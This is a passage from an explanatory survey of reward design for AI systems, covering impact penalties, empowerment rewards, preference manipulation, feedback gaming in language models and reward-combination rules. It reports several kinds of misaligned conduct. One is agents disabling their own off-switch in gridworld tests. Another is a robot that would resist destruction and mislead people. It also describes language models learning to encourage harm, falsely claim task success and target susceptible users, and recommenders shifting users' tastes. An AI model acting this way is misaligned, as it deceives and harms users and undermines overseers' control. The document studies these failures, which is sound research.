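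The guarantee fails under discounting, which most reinforcement learning uses. With γ = 0.99 and a reward of −1 per step, waiting forever gives a return of −1 / (1 − 0.99) = −100. If other people's prospects, after weighting, are worth −150, finishing at the next step gives −1 − 0.99 × 150 = −149.5, so the agent should wait. A designer could subtract what others could have expected at the start, so that finishing without harm adds no penalty. But an agent that had already done serious harm could still get a higher return by never finishing.

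### Protecting the agent's own options

Attainable utility preservation avoids guessing what other people value. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, start from the likelihood that designers will specify the reward wrongly and want to correct it later. An agent that has broken the equipment by then cannot do the corrected task. They therefore penalise actions that change how well the agent could pursue a set of other goals:

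reward = R(s, a) − λ · Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

R is the reward for the task, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Qᵢ(s, a) is the best return the agent could expect on auxiliary goal i after taking action a, and ∅ means doing nothing. Dividing by the second sum keeps the penalty on a similar scale across worlds.

The auxiliary goals can be random. Breaking a vase interferes with every goal that involves the vase, so a random set of goals will probably register the damage. By default the experiments used 30 random goals, but as few as five were enough. Turner and colleagues tested the method in five gridworlds, where the agent had to avoid

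- pushing a crate into a corner from which nobody could retrieve it;
- bumping into a person;
- disabling its own off-switch;
- rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt and then putting it back;
- blocking a pallet on its way to a person.

An agent that used the penalty and planned nine steps ahead passed all five tests. An ordinary learner failed the first three. A version that penalised only losses of ability failed the off-switch test, because avoiding shutdown increases what an agent can do. This is why the formula penalises gains in ability as well as losses.

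The method can also stop an agent from finishing its task. Reaching the goal ends the episode, so the agent can no longer pursue any of its auxiliary goals. The fraction in the formula is then 1, and the agent earns 1 − λ for success. This reward is negative when λ is above 1, and in the experiments the agent never finished in that case. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces the fixed λ with one that adjusts while the system runs, and provides guarantees on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes.

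Attainable utility preservation assumes almost nothing about what people want except that it depends on much the same conditions as the agent's own abilities. This assumption is plausible for vases and factory equipment but weaker where people differ from the agent, as the allergy scenario showed for a related method. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) makes the same criticism, that attainable utility preservation protects the agent's own options, and proposes a limit on harm to others that takes priority over the agent's goal.

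### Rewarding people's ability to act

Empowerment rewards protect people's options directly. In 2005 Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv defined empowerment as the most information that someone's actions can carry about what happens next. A person with four buttons that open four different doors has log₂ 4 = 2 bits of empowerment, but 0 bits if every button opens the same door. An assistant can increase the person's empowerment without knowing which door they prefer.

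The measure treats all outcomes as equally worth controlling. *Be Considerate* objects that features nobody cares about could influence the measure. For example, someone who can choose among 1,000 wallpapers scores about 10 bits, while someone who can choose between two doctors scores 1 bit.

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, count goals instead of information. They argue that people's actual goals change and that nobody can reliably identify them from behaviour, so their robot forms no beliefs about them. It considers a wide set of possible goals and estimates the chance p(g) that a person could reach each goal g if they pursued it. With the settings used in the experiment, the person's power W is

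W = log₂ Σ p(g)²

Squaring the chances favours reliable options. Someone who can be sure of reaching either of two goals has log₂ 2 = 1 bit. Someone who can choose between two coin tosses, each with two different outcomes, has a 50% chance of reaching whichever of the four goals they pick. The squared chances add up to 4 × 0.25 = 1, which gives 0 bits. The estimate also allows for human error, so the robot should not offer too many choices. In one simple model, the best number of options is about e^β − 1, where β measures how reliably the person picks the best option. When β is 2, that is about six options.

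The robot then combines everyone's power in a way that gives more weight to people who have little. Leaving out an exponent that discourages uneven power over time, its reward is

U = −(2^(−ξW₁) + 2^(−ξW₂) + …)

where W₁ and W₂ are the first and second person's power, and ξ sets the aversion to inequality. With ξ at 1 and two people who have 1 bit each, U is −(½ + ½) = −1. If the robot takes away one person's last choice, that person's term becomes 1, and U stays below −1 however much power the other person gains.

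This protection weakens as the number of people grows. With three people, U starts at −1.5. If one loses their last choice and the other two gain enormous power, U rises towards −1, so the robot would approve the exchange. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, prove more generally that gains to k other people cannot make up for the loss if k is at most 2^ξ − 1. Protecting one person against gains to a million others requires a ξ of about 20, at which point U depends almost entirely on whoever has the least power.

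The 2025 paper tested the reward in a gridworld where a locked door stood between a person and their goal. The robot did not know the goal and counted every open square as a possible one. In all five training runs it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. A robot trained with this reward can therefore help a person without knowing their goal, though in this gridworld opening the door was useful for many of the possible goals.

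Heitzig and Potham also predict some behaviour that people may not want. The robot would usually let people pause it but would prevent them from destroying it, because losing it permanently would reduce their power. It might mislead people about one another if correct beliefs would reduce what they could achieve. The robot has no main goal apart from human power. The 2026 paper mentions using power as a constraint on another objective, for example by requiring that power not fall below its starting level, but warns that there may be no policy that satisfies this.

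An empowerment reward is based on the assumption that people benefit from being able to reach more outcomes, whichever outcomes they prefer. The designer still has to decide which possible goals to count and whose empowerment to include. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) tested a reward that includes only the user. They generated 400 random layouts of a 5×5 grid containing a user, a bystander and an assistant that could move boxes, in four groups of 100 with different assistant abilities. An assistant trained to empower the user reduced the bystander's empowerment in 27% to 56% of layouts, depending on its abilities. An assistant that inferred the user's goal reduced it in 49% to 96%.

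The largest gap appeared when the assistant could also freeze the bystander for three steps. The goal-inferring assistant reduced the bystander's empowerment in 96% of those layouts, compared with 27% for the empowering one. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant treated the bystander's movements as interference, while the empowerment calculation already accounted for random movement by the bystander. In other layouts, the assistant harmed the bystander by leaving them trapped in a corner, because freeing them did nothing for the user. All these rates compare the assistant with one that acts at random, so they may include cases in which the random assistant happened to clear the bystander's path.

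Yang and colleagues then added the bystander's empowerment to the user's with equal weight. In 106 layouts where the user-only assistant had reduced the bystander's empowerment, the joint reward raised it in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. The user earned significantly less reward as a result. The equal weighting was a choice, and Yang and colleagues say there is no ground truth about whom to prioritise. With an empowerment reward, designers don't have to guess what each person wants, but they still have to set a caring coefficient for each person.

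## Keeping the system from changing what people want

The rewards described so far treat people's preferences as fixed. But a system that talks to people can also change their preferences, and that may be an easier way to get a high score than satisfying the ones they already have.

Suppose a system earns one point for each paperclip it makes that people want, and people want 100. If it makes 100, it earns 100 points. If it first persuades people to want 1,000 and then makes 1,000, it earns 1,000 points minus any it loses for the persuasion. If it loses 50, it earns 950, and persuasion is the better choice whenever it loses fewer than 900. The 900 new wishes count the same as the 100 old ones. People may even be content, because they have what they now want, so a satisfaction survey would not reveal the problem.

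A higher cost of persuasion protects people only if the system earns from a single order. At a cost of 950, persuasion earns 50 on one order, less than the 100 from serving the original wish. But if people reorder every month for a year, persuasion earns 12 × 1,000 − 950 = 11,050, while serving the original wish earns 1,200. This can happen even if nobody builds a system that intends to manipulate people, because training reinforces any behaviour that earns more reward by changing what people want.

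### One-off costs and lasting gains

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, put this structure into mathematics. The standard model of reinforcement learning has one fixed reward function that scores every step. Theirs lets the reward depend on the person's state of mind θ, which covers preferences, beliefs and emotions, and lets the system's actions change θ. If the person's state of mind at each step scores that step, the total is

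total = R(a₀; θ₀) + R(a₁; θ₁) + R(a₂; θ₂) + …

where aₜ is the system's action at step t and θₜ is the state of mind at that step. Recommender systems that maximise clicks over time come close to this total, since each click comes from the user as they are at that moment.

In the paper's main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob currently rates the conspiracy theories at −100, but seeing them turns him into a believer who rates them at +100. If doing nothing earns 0, then showing them for H steps earns −100 + 100(H − 1) = 100(H − 2). This total is positive from the third step onward because, as with the paperclips, the later gains outweigh the initial loss.

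Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for a person with two possible states of mind and a system that can permanently move them from the first to the second. If the average reward per step after the move is higher than the best average without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will always cause the move, because the one-time loss of reward from causing it becomes negligible when averaged over enough steps.

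This suggests making the system short-sighted. A system that looked only one step ahead would leave Bob alone, but some kinds of influence increase reward only in the short run. Clickbait gets more clicks today but erodes the user's trust later, so a short-sighted recommender chooses it, unlike a far-sighted one. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason. Changing the horizon removes some incentives to influence people and can create others.

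### Judging by earlier or later preferences

A designer could judge outcomes by the preferences people held at the start. If people originally wanted 100 paperclips, a system that made 1,000 would get a reward of only 100, and persuading people to want more would reduce that to 50. The system would therefore do better by making the 100 they originally wanted.

The drawback is that people also change their minds for good reasons. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot whose reward is based on what a user wanted at sign-up, when he endorsed unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot would keep encouraging those patterns even if he would otherwise have come to question them. Updating the reward periodically may not help, because a person whom the system has kept in the same state of mind will express the same preferences again. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026)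 raises a similar worry that assistants aiming to satisfy a user's current preferences can miss later changes in the user or in society.

Rewarding a system for satisfying people's starting preferences doesn't remove its incentive to change people. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he isn't pursuing it and it would not make him happy. A system that serves this ambition pushes him into poetry. When he finds that he hates it, the system keeps pushing because its reward still depends on his original preferences.

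A second option is to use the preferences people would have had without the system. This allows for ordinary growing up and changes of taste, and it still gives no credit for the 900 paperclips that people want only because of the persuasion. But nobody can observe those preferences, so they have to be estimated. This option also gives no credit when the system changes preferences for the better. If a good tutor gets a student to enjoy proofs they would otherwise have gone on hating, the reward would score the extra lessons by the preferences of a student who still hates proofs.

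People often understand their interests better afterwards, which is an argument for judging by later reflection. But this option gives the system the most freedom to change what people want, because their earlier views no longer count. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. The assistant learns that soothing her worries about her health leads to more satisfaction than nagging her about vegetables. In the end, Alice eats badly, feels fine about it and judges the assistant favourably. The simulated hindsight in Liang and colleagues' shopping experiment avoided this problem, because a buyer who needed 8K resolution at the start still needed it at the end.

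### Penalising the shift

Another remedy keeps current preferences in the reward and subtracts points for changing them. If the penalty is λ for each extra paperclip that people have come to want, and persuading them lowers the reward by 50, the total reward for persuasion is 950 − 900λ. This is less than 100 when λ is above about 0.94.

Tastes in news or music are harder to measure than wishes for paperclips. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposed a way to estimate how a recommender would shift users' preferences before releasing it. The researchers trained a neural network on records of what earlier recommenders had shown people and what those people had picked. The network inferred each user's preferences from those choices and predicted how they would develop under a new recommender. The researchers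 then compared the predicted preferences with the user's initial preferences and with the "natural" preferences that would develop if the recommender showed items at random.

Their penalised training maximises

score = E(current) + ν₁ · E(initial) + ν₂ · E(natural)

Each E is the value of the items the user picked, as judged by one set of preferences. The weights ν₁ and ν₂ were both set to 1 in the experiment. A recommender that changes a user's tastes and then caters to them scores high on the first term and low on the other two.

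The test used simulated users, because nobody can observe a real person's preferences directly. These users chose more predictably when they held certain tastes, so a recommender could get more reward by shifting them toward those tastes. The table gives the average total value of the chosen items over a simulated run.

| Recommender | Judged by current preferences | By initial preferences | By natural preferences |
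|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short-sighted, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender without a penalty earned the most engagement, but its users ended up happy to choose items they would originally have found worthless. The penalty largely prevented this change, but it also cut engagement by 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28. The paper describes this loss as slight, though a company that depends on engagement may consider it large.

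Those figures come from training directly on the simulated users, which would mean experimenting on people if the users were real. Training the penalised recommender on the neural network's predictions instead gave results nearly as good, at 5.48, 5.61 and 4.43. The predictions overestimated the unpenalised recommender but still ranked it below the penalised one. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they built the simulation so that the recommender would benefit from manipulating users, and that real preferences change in more complicated ways. The "natural" baseline is not neutral, because random recommendations also moved the simulated users' tastes, though toward a different region from the one the trained recommenders favoured.

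A penalty on change also blocks change that people want. If someone asks a music service to broaden their taste, the score counts the resulting shift as damage. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) offers a partial answer by replacing the penalty with two caps, one on the total difference from a baseline and one on how fast that difference may grow. A listener could then acquire a taste for jazz over a few months. But the caps measure only distance and speed, so they would allow an equally gradual move toward conspiracy theories. Someone still has to choose the baseline.

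### Removing the incentive

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) aims to remove a system's incentive to change what people want, without penalizing the change itself. An action by the paperclip system can affect its reward along two causal paths, by changing how many paperclips exist and by changing how many paperclips people want. A path-specific objective counts only the first effect.

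The designer first marks part of the world as "delicate", meaning that it is hard to write a reward for and easy to damage on purpose. People's preferences are the standard example. The designer then picks a default action, such as not trying to persuade anyone, and simulates how preferences would develop after it. Training then scores each action by combining its real effects on everything else with the simulated preferences. If the system persuades people to want more paperclips and makes 1,000, the score is still calculated as if they wanted 100, so persuading them does not raise it.

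An example shows how a path-specific objective differs from a penalty. An agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1. The short path earns 10, but a person is standing on it, whom the agent could push into the river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and collects 10. An agent with the path-specific objective takes the long path, because it is scored as if the person would stay there whatever it did. If the person falls into the river by accident, this agent takes the short path. Similarly, if a craze for paper sculpture led people to want 1,000 paperclips, the system would make 1,000, whereas a system tied to people's starting preferences would still be rewarded for only 100.

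An agent with no incentive to change people may still change them. Farquhar and colleagues tested their path-specific objective on simulated recommenders whose users grew more interested in whatever they saw. It slowed the drift in users' preferences with no meaningful loss of accuracy, but did not stop it. Even random recommendations caused some drift, and accurate ones caused more because they repeatedly showed each user the same topics. The method is safe only where preferences are "stable", meaning that actions not aimed at them are unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political views may be fairly stable, since people already hear from many sides, but they add that a recommender designed only to interest a user will radicalise them if the content that most interests them happens to be radicalising.

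Experiments alone cannot reveal path-specific effects that extend over more than one step, so designers using this method need a simulator or further assumptions. A tutor with this objective also gets no credit for making a student curious, even when the student came for that.

### Why every choice of preferences has a drawback

In a 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues compared eight rules, including some like those above. They also considered trusting one set of preferences chosen in advance, and forbidding the system from altering how a person's preferences develop at all. In their examples, every rule either led to influence that seems objectionable or was so cautious that the system could do almost nothing.

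Which policy is best for a person can depend on which of their possible preferences is used to judge it. Bob now wants the system never to show him conspiracy theories, but if he came to believe them, he would want it always to show them. No policy is best by both preferences, so someone has to decide which one to use.

That decision seems easy only because the example involves conspiracy theories. Suppose instead that the system can take a reluctant man running. He rates the first run at −100, comes to love running, and rates every later run at +100. The numbers are the same as in Bob's case, yet many people would welcome this influence. Any rule that uses only these numbers has to treat the two cases alike, so if it protects Bob from conspiracy theories, it also prevents the system from taking the other man running.

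Carroll and colleagues' own proposal allows a policy only if every self the person could become would rate it at least as highly as doing nothing. Among the policies that pass, the system picks one that no other beats for every self. But for both Bob and the runner, doing nothing is the only policy that passes. The paper gives counterexamples to eight plausible rules but does not prove that a better rule is impossible. It also notes that people manage to help one another acceptably without having solved the problem.

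More information would help, especially about how a change happened. Simon's *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026) separates persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) applies a similar idea to testing by measuring both how often a model uses manipulative techniques and whether people's beliefs and behaviour change.

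Good changes are harder to tell from bad ones in records of what people say. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) examined people's judgements over time about who should receive a kidney, and found signs of several kinds of change, some of which may have been real moral learning. A designer would want to follow the learning and average out the noise, and these require different methods. *Who's in Charge?*, a study of Claude conversations, instructed its classifier to count a change of values as distortion only if the user linked their regret or discomfort to something the AI had said. That rule avoids mistaking growth for harm, but it would miss Bob because he has no regrets.

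### Language models trained on users' feedback

These arguments are about incentives, but a training method may never discover the behaviour that the incentive favours. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models would discover it in four settings. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained for safety. Other language models played the users and rated the replies. In each round, the researchers trained the model toward the best-rated conversations and away from the worst-rated ones.

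| Setting | What earned good ratings | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Support for a harmful wish | Encourage drug use, violence or theft |
| Booking with a faulty tool | Not mentioning the error | Claim success, or cast doubt on the trip |
| Advice about a risky first step | The user taking the step and enjoying it | Leave out the drawbacks |
| Political questions | Agreement | Agree with even extreme views |

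The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, developed it too.

In the first version of the therapy setting, every user rewarded harmful encouragement, which is unrealistic. The researchers therefore made most users reward sound advice and left only a small share who rewarded harmful encouragement. Even when that share was 2%, the model learned to recognise those users from their background details and gave harmful encouragement only to them. Making such users rare gives little protection here, because a model that can tell the two groups apart gains more approval by giving each group what it rewards than by treating everyone the same.

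Two mitigations had mixed results. The researchers first added standard safety data to the training data, up to three quarters of the total. This barely reduced the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, but it improved the model's scores on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity, so the model looked safer than it was. They then used another model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations from the training data, which helped in several cases. In the booking setting, however, the filter missed subtler failures, so training still rewarded them. The model stopped lying about the booking and instead learned to talk users out of the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

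The researchers also let one of the trained models write out its reasoning before replying. The reasoning almost always justified the harmful advice by appealing to the user's wellbeing. Such reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer, but the result suggests that a system's stated concern for users' wellbeing is weak evidence that it promotes their wellbeing.

The experiment shows that ordinary training can produce these strategies when the feedback rewards them. It is weaker evidence of how often real people give such feedback, because the researchers wrote the instructions for the simulated users. It also did not show models changing what people value. Williams and colleagues chose the term "feedback gaming" because their models mostly exploited what users already rewarded. In the advice setting, which comes closest to the paperclip example, the model influenced a decision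 and then received better ratings, but the interaction lasted only two turns. In trials with up to ten turns, training became unstable and the harm did not increase.

Developers have since used feedback from real users on a large scale. OpenAI withdrew a sycophantic update to GPT-4o in April 2025 after adding a reward based on users' ratings. The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a recommender for the video app Kuaishou that learns from its users' reactions. The report argues that these reactions reflect real preferences and so reduce the risk that the system will exploit errors in a reward model. In an online test, training on reactions raised time spent in the app by 0.299%, compared with 0.269% for training on a reward model. The argument is sound for errors in the reward model, but it doesn't address the problem that Williams and colleagues studied, in which the system exploits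 the reactions themselves. The increase in time spent doesn't show whether the recommender served users' tastes or shifted them, because we would expect an increase in either case.

### How much influence AI has in practice

The paperclip system gains from persuasion only if persuasion works and takes few resources. AI persuasion works well in conversations set up for the purpose. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 people and found AI more persuasive than champion debaters. AI was also nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) found that leading models changed political views more than standard campaign advertisements did. *Brief chatbot interactions produce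 lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) found that short conversations changed how wrong people judged certain acts to be, and that the change was still there two weeks later.

In all of these studies, the researchers arranged the conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, instead tested persuasion during ordinary use of a chatbot. They built their own assistant and recruited 3,160 registered voters in three US states, who used it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, one group's assistant had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. The other participants had an ordinary assistant, and at the end some of them had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued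 against their view.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about a payment of $1,500 a month, the covert argument shifted answers by 1 percentage point, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the open conversation shifted them by 21 points.

The effect was small partly because the covert arguments had few openings. After five weeks only a third of the covert group had seen basic income mentioned, so the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's home page. By the end the share was still only 60%. But rarity doesn't fully explain the result, because the estimated effect was 0.068 even among people who received the covert arguments, and people whose habits offered more openings heard more arguments without changing their views more. The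 covert remarks were also short, with a median of 54 words per conversation compared with 212 in the open one. This may have weakened them, since Hackenburg and colleagues attributed AI's persuasive advantage over people to the amount of information it can supply.

Users in the covert persuasion group were also slightly more likely to feel that the assistant was biased or trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it. Arguing more openly would probably put users off more. When Velez and colleagues generated replies to the same messages under the covert and the open instructions, a reward model scored the open ones 0.41 standard deviations lower. Training for approval would therefore discourage this kind of open campaigning, even as it encourages flattery.

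Other evidence fits these results. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that the strong effects seen in studies have not appeared in the real world, although any political campaign can use the technology. The evidence therefore suggests that it would be hard for a chatbot to change many people's political views without their noticing.

The field experiment by Velez and colleagues is less reassuring about a system that learns from reward, because their assistant had a fixed, deliberately restrained instruction about basic income, a subject that seldom came up. A system in training would try many approaches and keep what worked, and it could concentrate on the users who respond, as the models in the therapy setting did with 2% of their users. Its reward would also depend on preferences that come up far more often, such as whether a student wants to work through a problem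 or be given the answer. A study assistant has a chance to influence that preference in almost every conversation, and no comparable field experiment has measured how far it could shift it.

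## Choosing a rule for combining the goals

The chosen measures give the study assistant separate scores for the task, the user's approval and the user's wellbeing. Training also needs a rule for deciding which set of scores is best. The table gives invented scores from 0 to 1 for four ways of responding to a student whose essay is due in the morning.

| Behaviour | What the assistant does | Task | Approval | Wellbeing |
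|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasing | Writes most of the essay and praises the student throughout | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.30 |
| Driven | Writes the whole essay to a high standard, with little talk | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Balanced | Plans the essay with the student and comments on each draft | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Cautious | Asks questions and writes nothing | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.90 |

All four are on the Pareto front, meaning that no other behaviour in the table does at least as well as any of them on every goal and better on at least one. Choosing which to train therefore requires a rule for combining the scores, and each of the four wins under some reasonable rule.

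### The weighted sum

The simplest rule multiplies each score by a fixed weight and adds the results:

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + w₃r₃

*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), a review of ideas from neuroscience, describes this as the traditional way to give a system several goals. The table shows it with two sets of weights, in the order task, approval, wellbeing.

| Behaviour | Weights 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | Weights 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 |
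|---|---|---|
| Pleasing | 0.42 + 0.19 + 0.06 = 0.67 | 0.14 + 0.57 + 0.06 = **0.77** |
| Driven | 0.57 + 0.12 + 0.09 = **0.78** | 0.19 + 0.36 + 0.09 = 0.64 |
| Balanced | 0.45 + 0.14 + 0.14 = 0.73 | 0.15 + 0.42 + 0.14 = 0.71 |
| Cautious | 0.24 + 0.13 + 0.18 = 0.55 | 0.08 + 0.39 + 0.18 = 0.65 |

Driven wins when the task has most of the weight, and Pleasing wins when approval does. These are the two worst behaviours for the student, and wellbeing has the same weight in both columns.

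The weights set a fixed exchange rate between the goals. With 0.6 on the task and 0.2 on wellbeing, a gain of 0.1 on the task makes up for a loss of 0.3 in wellbeing, whether wellbeing falls from 0.9 to 0.6 or from 0.3 to 0. A fixed rate suits goals that can replace each other steadily, such as money spent on electricity and money spent on parts, but it suits a person's wellbeing badly. *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (2025) identifies two faults this causes in language model training. Several slightly good scores can hide one that is dangerously low, and training keeps improving scores that are already satisfactory when it should be raising the bad ones.

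A weighted sum also lets a system collect the easy points and skip the hard ones. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's account of training an AI agent, describes a reward that added points for a correct answer to points for good conduct, such as basing the answer on sources and not repeating searches. This produced better behaviour than rewarding correctness alone. But the agent earned the conduct points even when its answer was wrong, and good conduct is often easier to learn than correctness. The same could happen to the study assistant if encouraging phrases raised its wellbeing score more easily than good teaching did.

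The last problem is geometric. Take only the task and wellbeing scores, and replace Balanced with a weaker compromise called Steady, which scores 0.66 on both. Pleasing drops out, because Driven beats it on both of these goals. If w is the weight on the task and 1 − w is the weight on wellbeing, the totals are

Driven = 0.45 + 0.5w

Cautious = 0.90 − 0.5w

Steady = 0.66

Driven beats Steady when w is above 0.42, and Cautious beats Steady when w is below 0.48. These ranges cover every value of w, so Steady never wins, even though neither alternative matches it on both goals. On a graph of the two scores, Steady lies in a dent in the Pareto front, just below the straight line from Driven to Cautious. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) notes that fixed weights provably miss such points and argues that the problem is especially serious for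 language models because their scores respond very irregularly to training. A designer who tries many sets of weights and sees only extreme behaviours may wrongly conclude that no compromise exists.

### The product

Multiplying the scores makes it harder for one goal to pay for another:

R = r₁ × r₂ × r₃

| Behaviour | Product |
|---|---|
| Pleasing | 0.70 × 0.95 × 0.30 = 0.20 |
| Driven | 0.95 × 0.60 × 0.45 = 0.26 |
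| Balanced | 0.75 × 0.70 × 0.70 = **0.37** |
| Cautious | 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.90 = 0.23 |

Doubling any score doubles the product, whether wellbeing rises from 0.30 to 0.60 or from 0.45 to 0.90. The lowest score therefore needs the smallest increase to double the product, and a score of 0 on any goal makes the product 0. The product can also be highest for the compromise that the weighted sum missed. With Steady again in place of Balanced, and only task and wellbeing counted, Steady scores 0.44, compared with 0.43 for Driven and 0.36 for Cautious.

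Logarithms show how the two rules are related:

ln(r₁ × r₂ × r₃) = ln r₁ + ln r₂ + ln r₃

The product ranks behaviours in the same order as a sum of logarithms, and a logarithm drops steeply as a score approaches 0. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) used a similar rule. It transformed two rewards before adding them, so that a reply had to do well on both, as with a logical AND. Models trained on the transformed sum did better than those trained on the plain sum. This gain came mainly from the AND effect when training moved the model only a little from its starting point. The gain grew as training moved the model further, because the transformation also made the model less likely to exploit errors in the reward models.

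Multiplying scores works only if they have a meaningful zero. If scores can be negative, two bad ones multiply to a good one, since −0.5 × −0.8 = 0.4. Moving the zero point can also change which behaviour wins. Adding 10 to every wellbeing score doesn't change the gaps between behaviours, but the products become 6.8 for Pleasing, 6.0 for Driven, 5.6 for Balanced and 2.8 for Cautious. Training a reward model on comparisons determines only the gaps between its scores, so a designer has to calibrate them before multiplying. A weighted sum doesn't have this problem, because adding 10 to every wellbeing score raises every total by the same amount.

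### OpenAI's safe-completions

OpenAI trained GPT-5 with a reward that multiplies the scores for the separate goals, as Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) describe in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*. OpenAI had trained earlier models to judge the user's request and then either comply fully or refuse, so their behaviour depended on how the request was worded. Its model o3 gave full technical details for igniting a firework compound from a distance when the request read like an engineering problem, but refused a blunter request for the same information.

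Safe-completion training judges the reply instead. In an opening stage, the model learns from examples written with the safety policy in view. Each example answers fully, gives only general guidance, or declines with a reason and some alternatives. Reinforcement learning follows, in which two reward models score each reply from 0 to 1:

reward = helpfulness × safety

A reply scores 1 for safety if it fully complies with the policy, 0 if it is a severe or definite violation, and somewhere in between if it is borderline. A reply is directly helpful if it does what the user asked, and indirectly helpful if it supports the user's underlying wellbeing and goals through sound alternatives and a well-explained refusal. A single helpfulness score covers both kinds and is high if the reply does well on either.

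Suppose the reward is a helpfulness score multiplied by a safety score, and someone asks for instructions that would help them hurt people. A complete answer might score 0.95 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, for a reward of 0. A bare refusal might score 0.1 and 1, for a reward of 0.1. A refusal that points to useful and harmless information might score 0.6 and 1, for a reward of 0.6. Multiplying the scores therefore rewards the model for being as useful as it safely can, whereas a reward based only on correct refusal would treat both refusals alike.

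Yuan and colleagues describe the aim as maximising helpfulness while strictly adhering to the policy. Multiplying the helpfulness and safety scores doesn't enforce strict adherence, because greater helpfulness can offset a lower safety score. A reply with helpfulness 0.9 and safety 0.8 scores 0.72, while a fully safe reply with helpfulness 0.7 scores 0.70. In general, a reply with safety 0.8 scores higher than a fully safe one whenever it is more than 1.25 times as helpful. Only a safety score of 0 can't be offset, so the strictness of the rule depends on how readily the safety model gives a 0.

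OpenAI tested the method on two pairs of models. The models in the controlled pair had the same architecture, amount of safety training and other data, and differed only in whether safety training used refusals or safe-completions. The other pair was o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, which also differ in many other ways. The researchers took about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic and generated four answers per prompt from each model. Another model graded every answer as safe or unsafe and rated the safe ones for helpfulness from 1 to 4. "Dual-use" prompts are those whose purpose is unclear and whose answers could be used for legitimate or harmful ends.

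| Measure | Controlled pair: effect of safe-completions | GPT-5 Thinking compared with o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety on benign prompts | About the same | Higher |
| Safety on dual-use prompts | Higher | 9 percentage points higher |
| Safety on malicious prompts | About the same | 10 percentage points higher |
| Helpfulness of safe answers | Slightly higher on benign and dual-use prompts, over 1 point higher on malicious ones | Higher on all three |
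| Severity of unsafe answers | Lower | Lower |
| 620 prompts related to biological risk | Same safety, helpfulness about 0.5 points higher | Safety and helpfulness both much higher |

On the biological prompts, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. The controlled model did slightly worse than its refusal-trained counterpart on malicious requests, but Yuan and colleagues think the extra failures were probably minor.

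They also had people compare answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. Three to five reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, judged each comparison. In the controlled pair, the reviewers rated 90% of the safe-completion answers safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained ones, and found the safe-completion answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. They rated 90% of GPT-5's answers safe, compared with 85% of o3's, and found GPT-5's answer more helpful in 56% of comparisons and less helpful in 32%. The safe-completion model gave a third fewer clearly unsafe answers than the refusal-trained one, and GPT-5 gave half as many as o3.

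The human ratings are more convincing evidence than the automatic scores. The automatic scale gave 1 point to a bare refusal and 2 to a reply that offered safety education or general wellbeing guidance, so part of the large gain on malicious prompts reflects training toward such replies. The human reviewers didn't use that scale and still preferred the safe-completion models.

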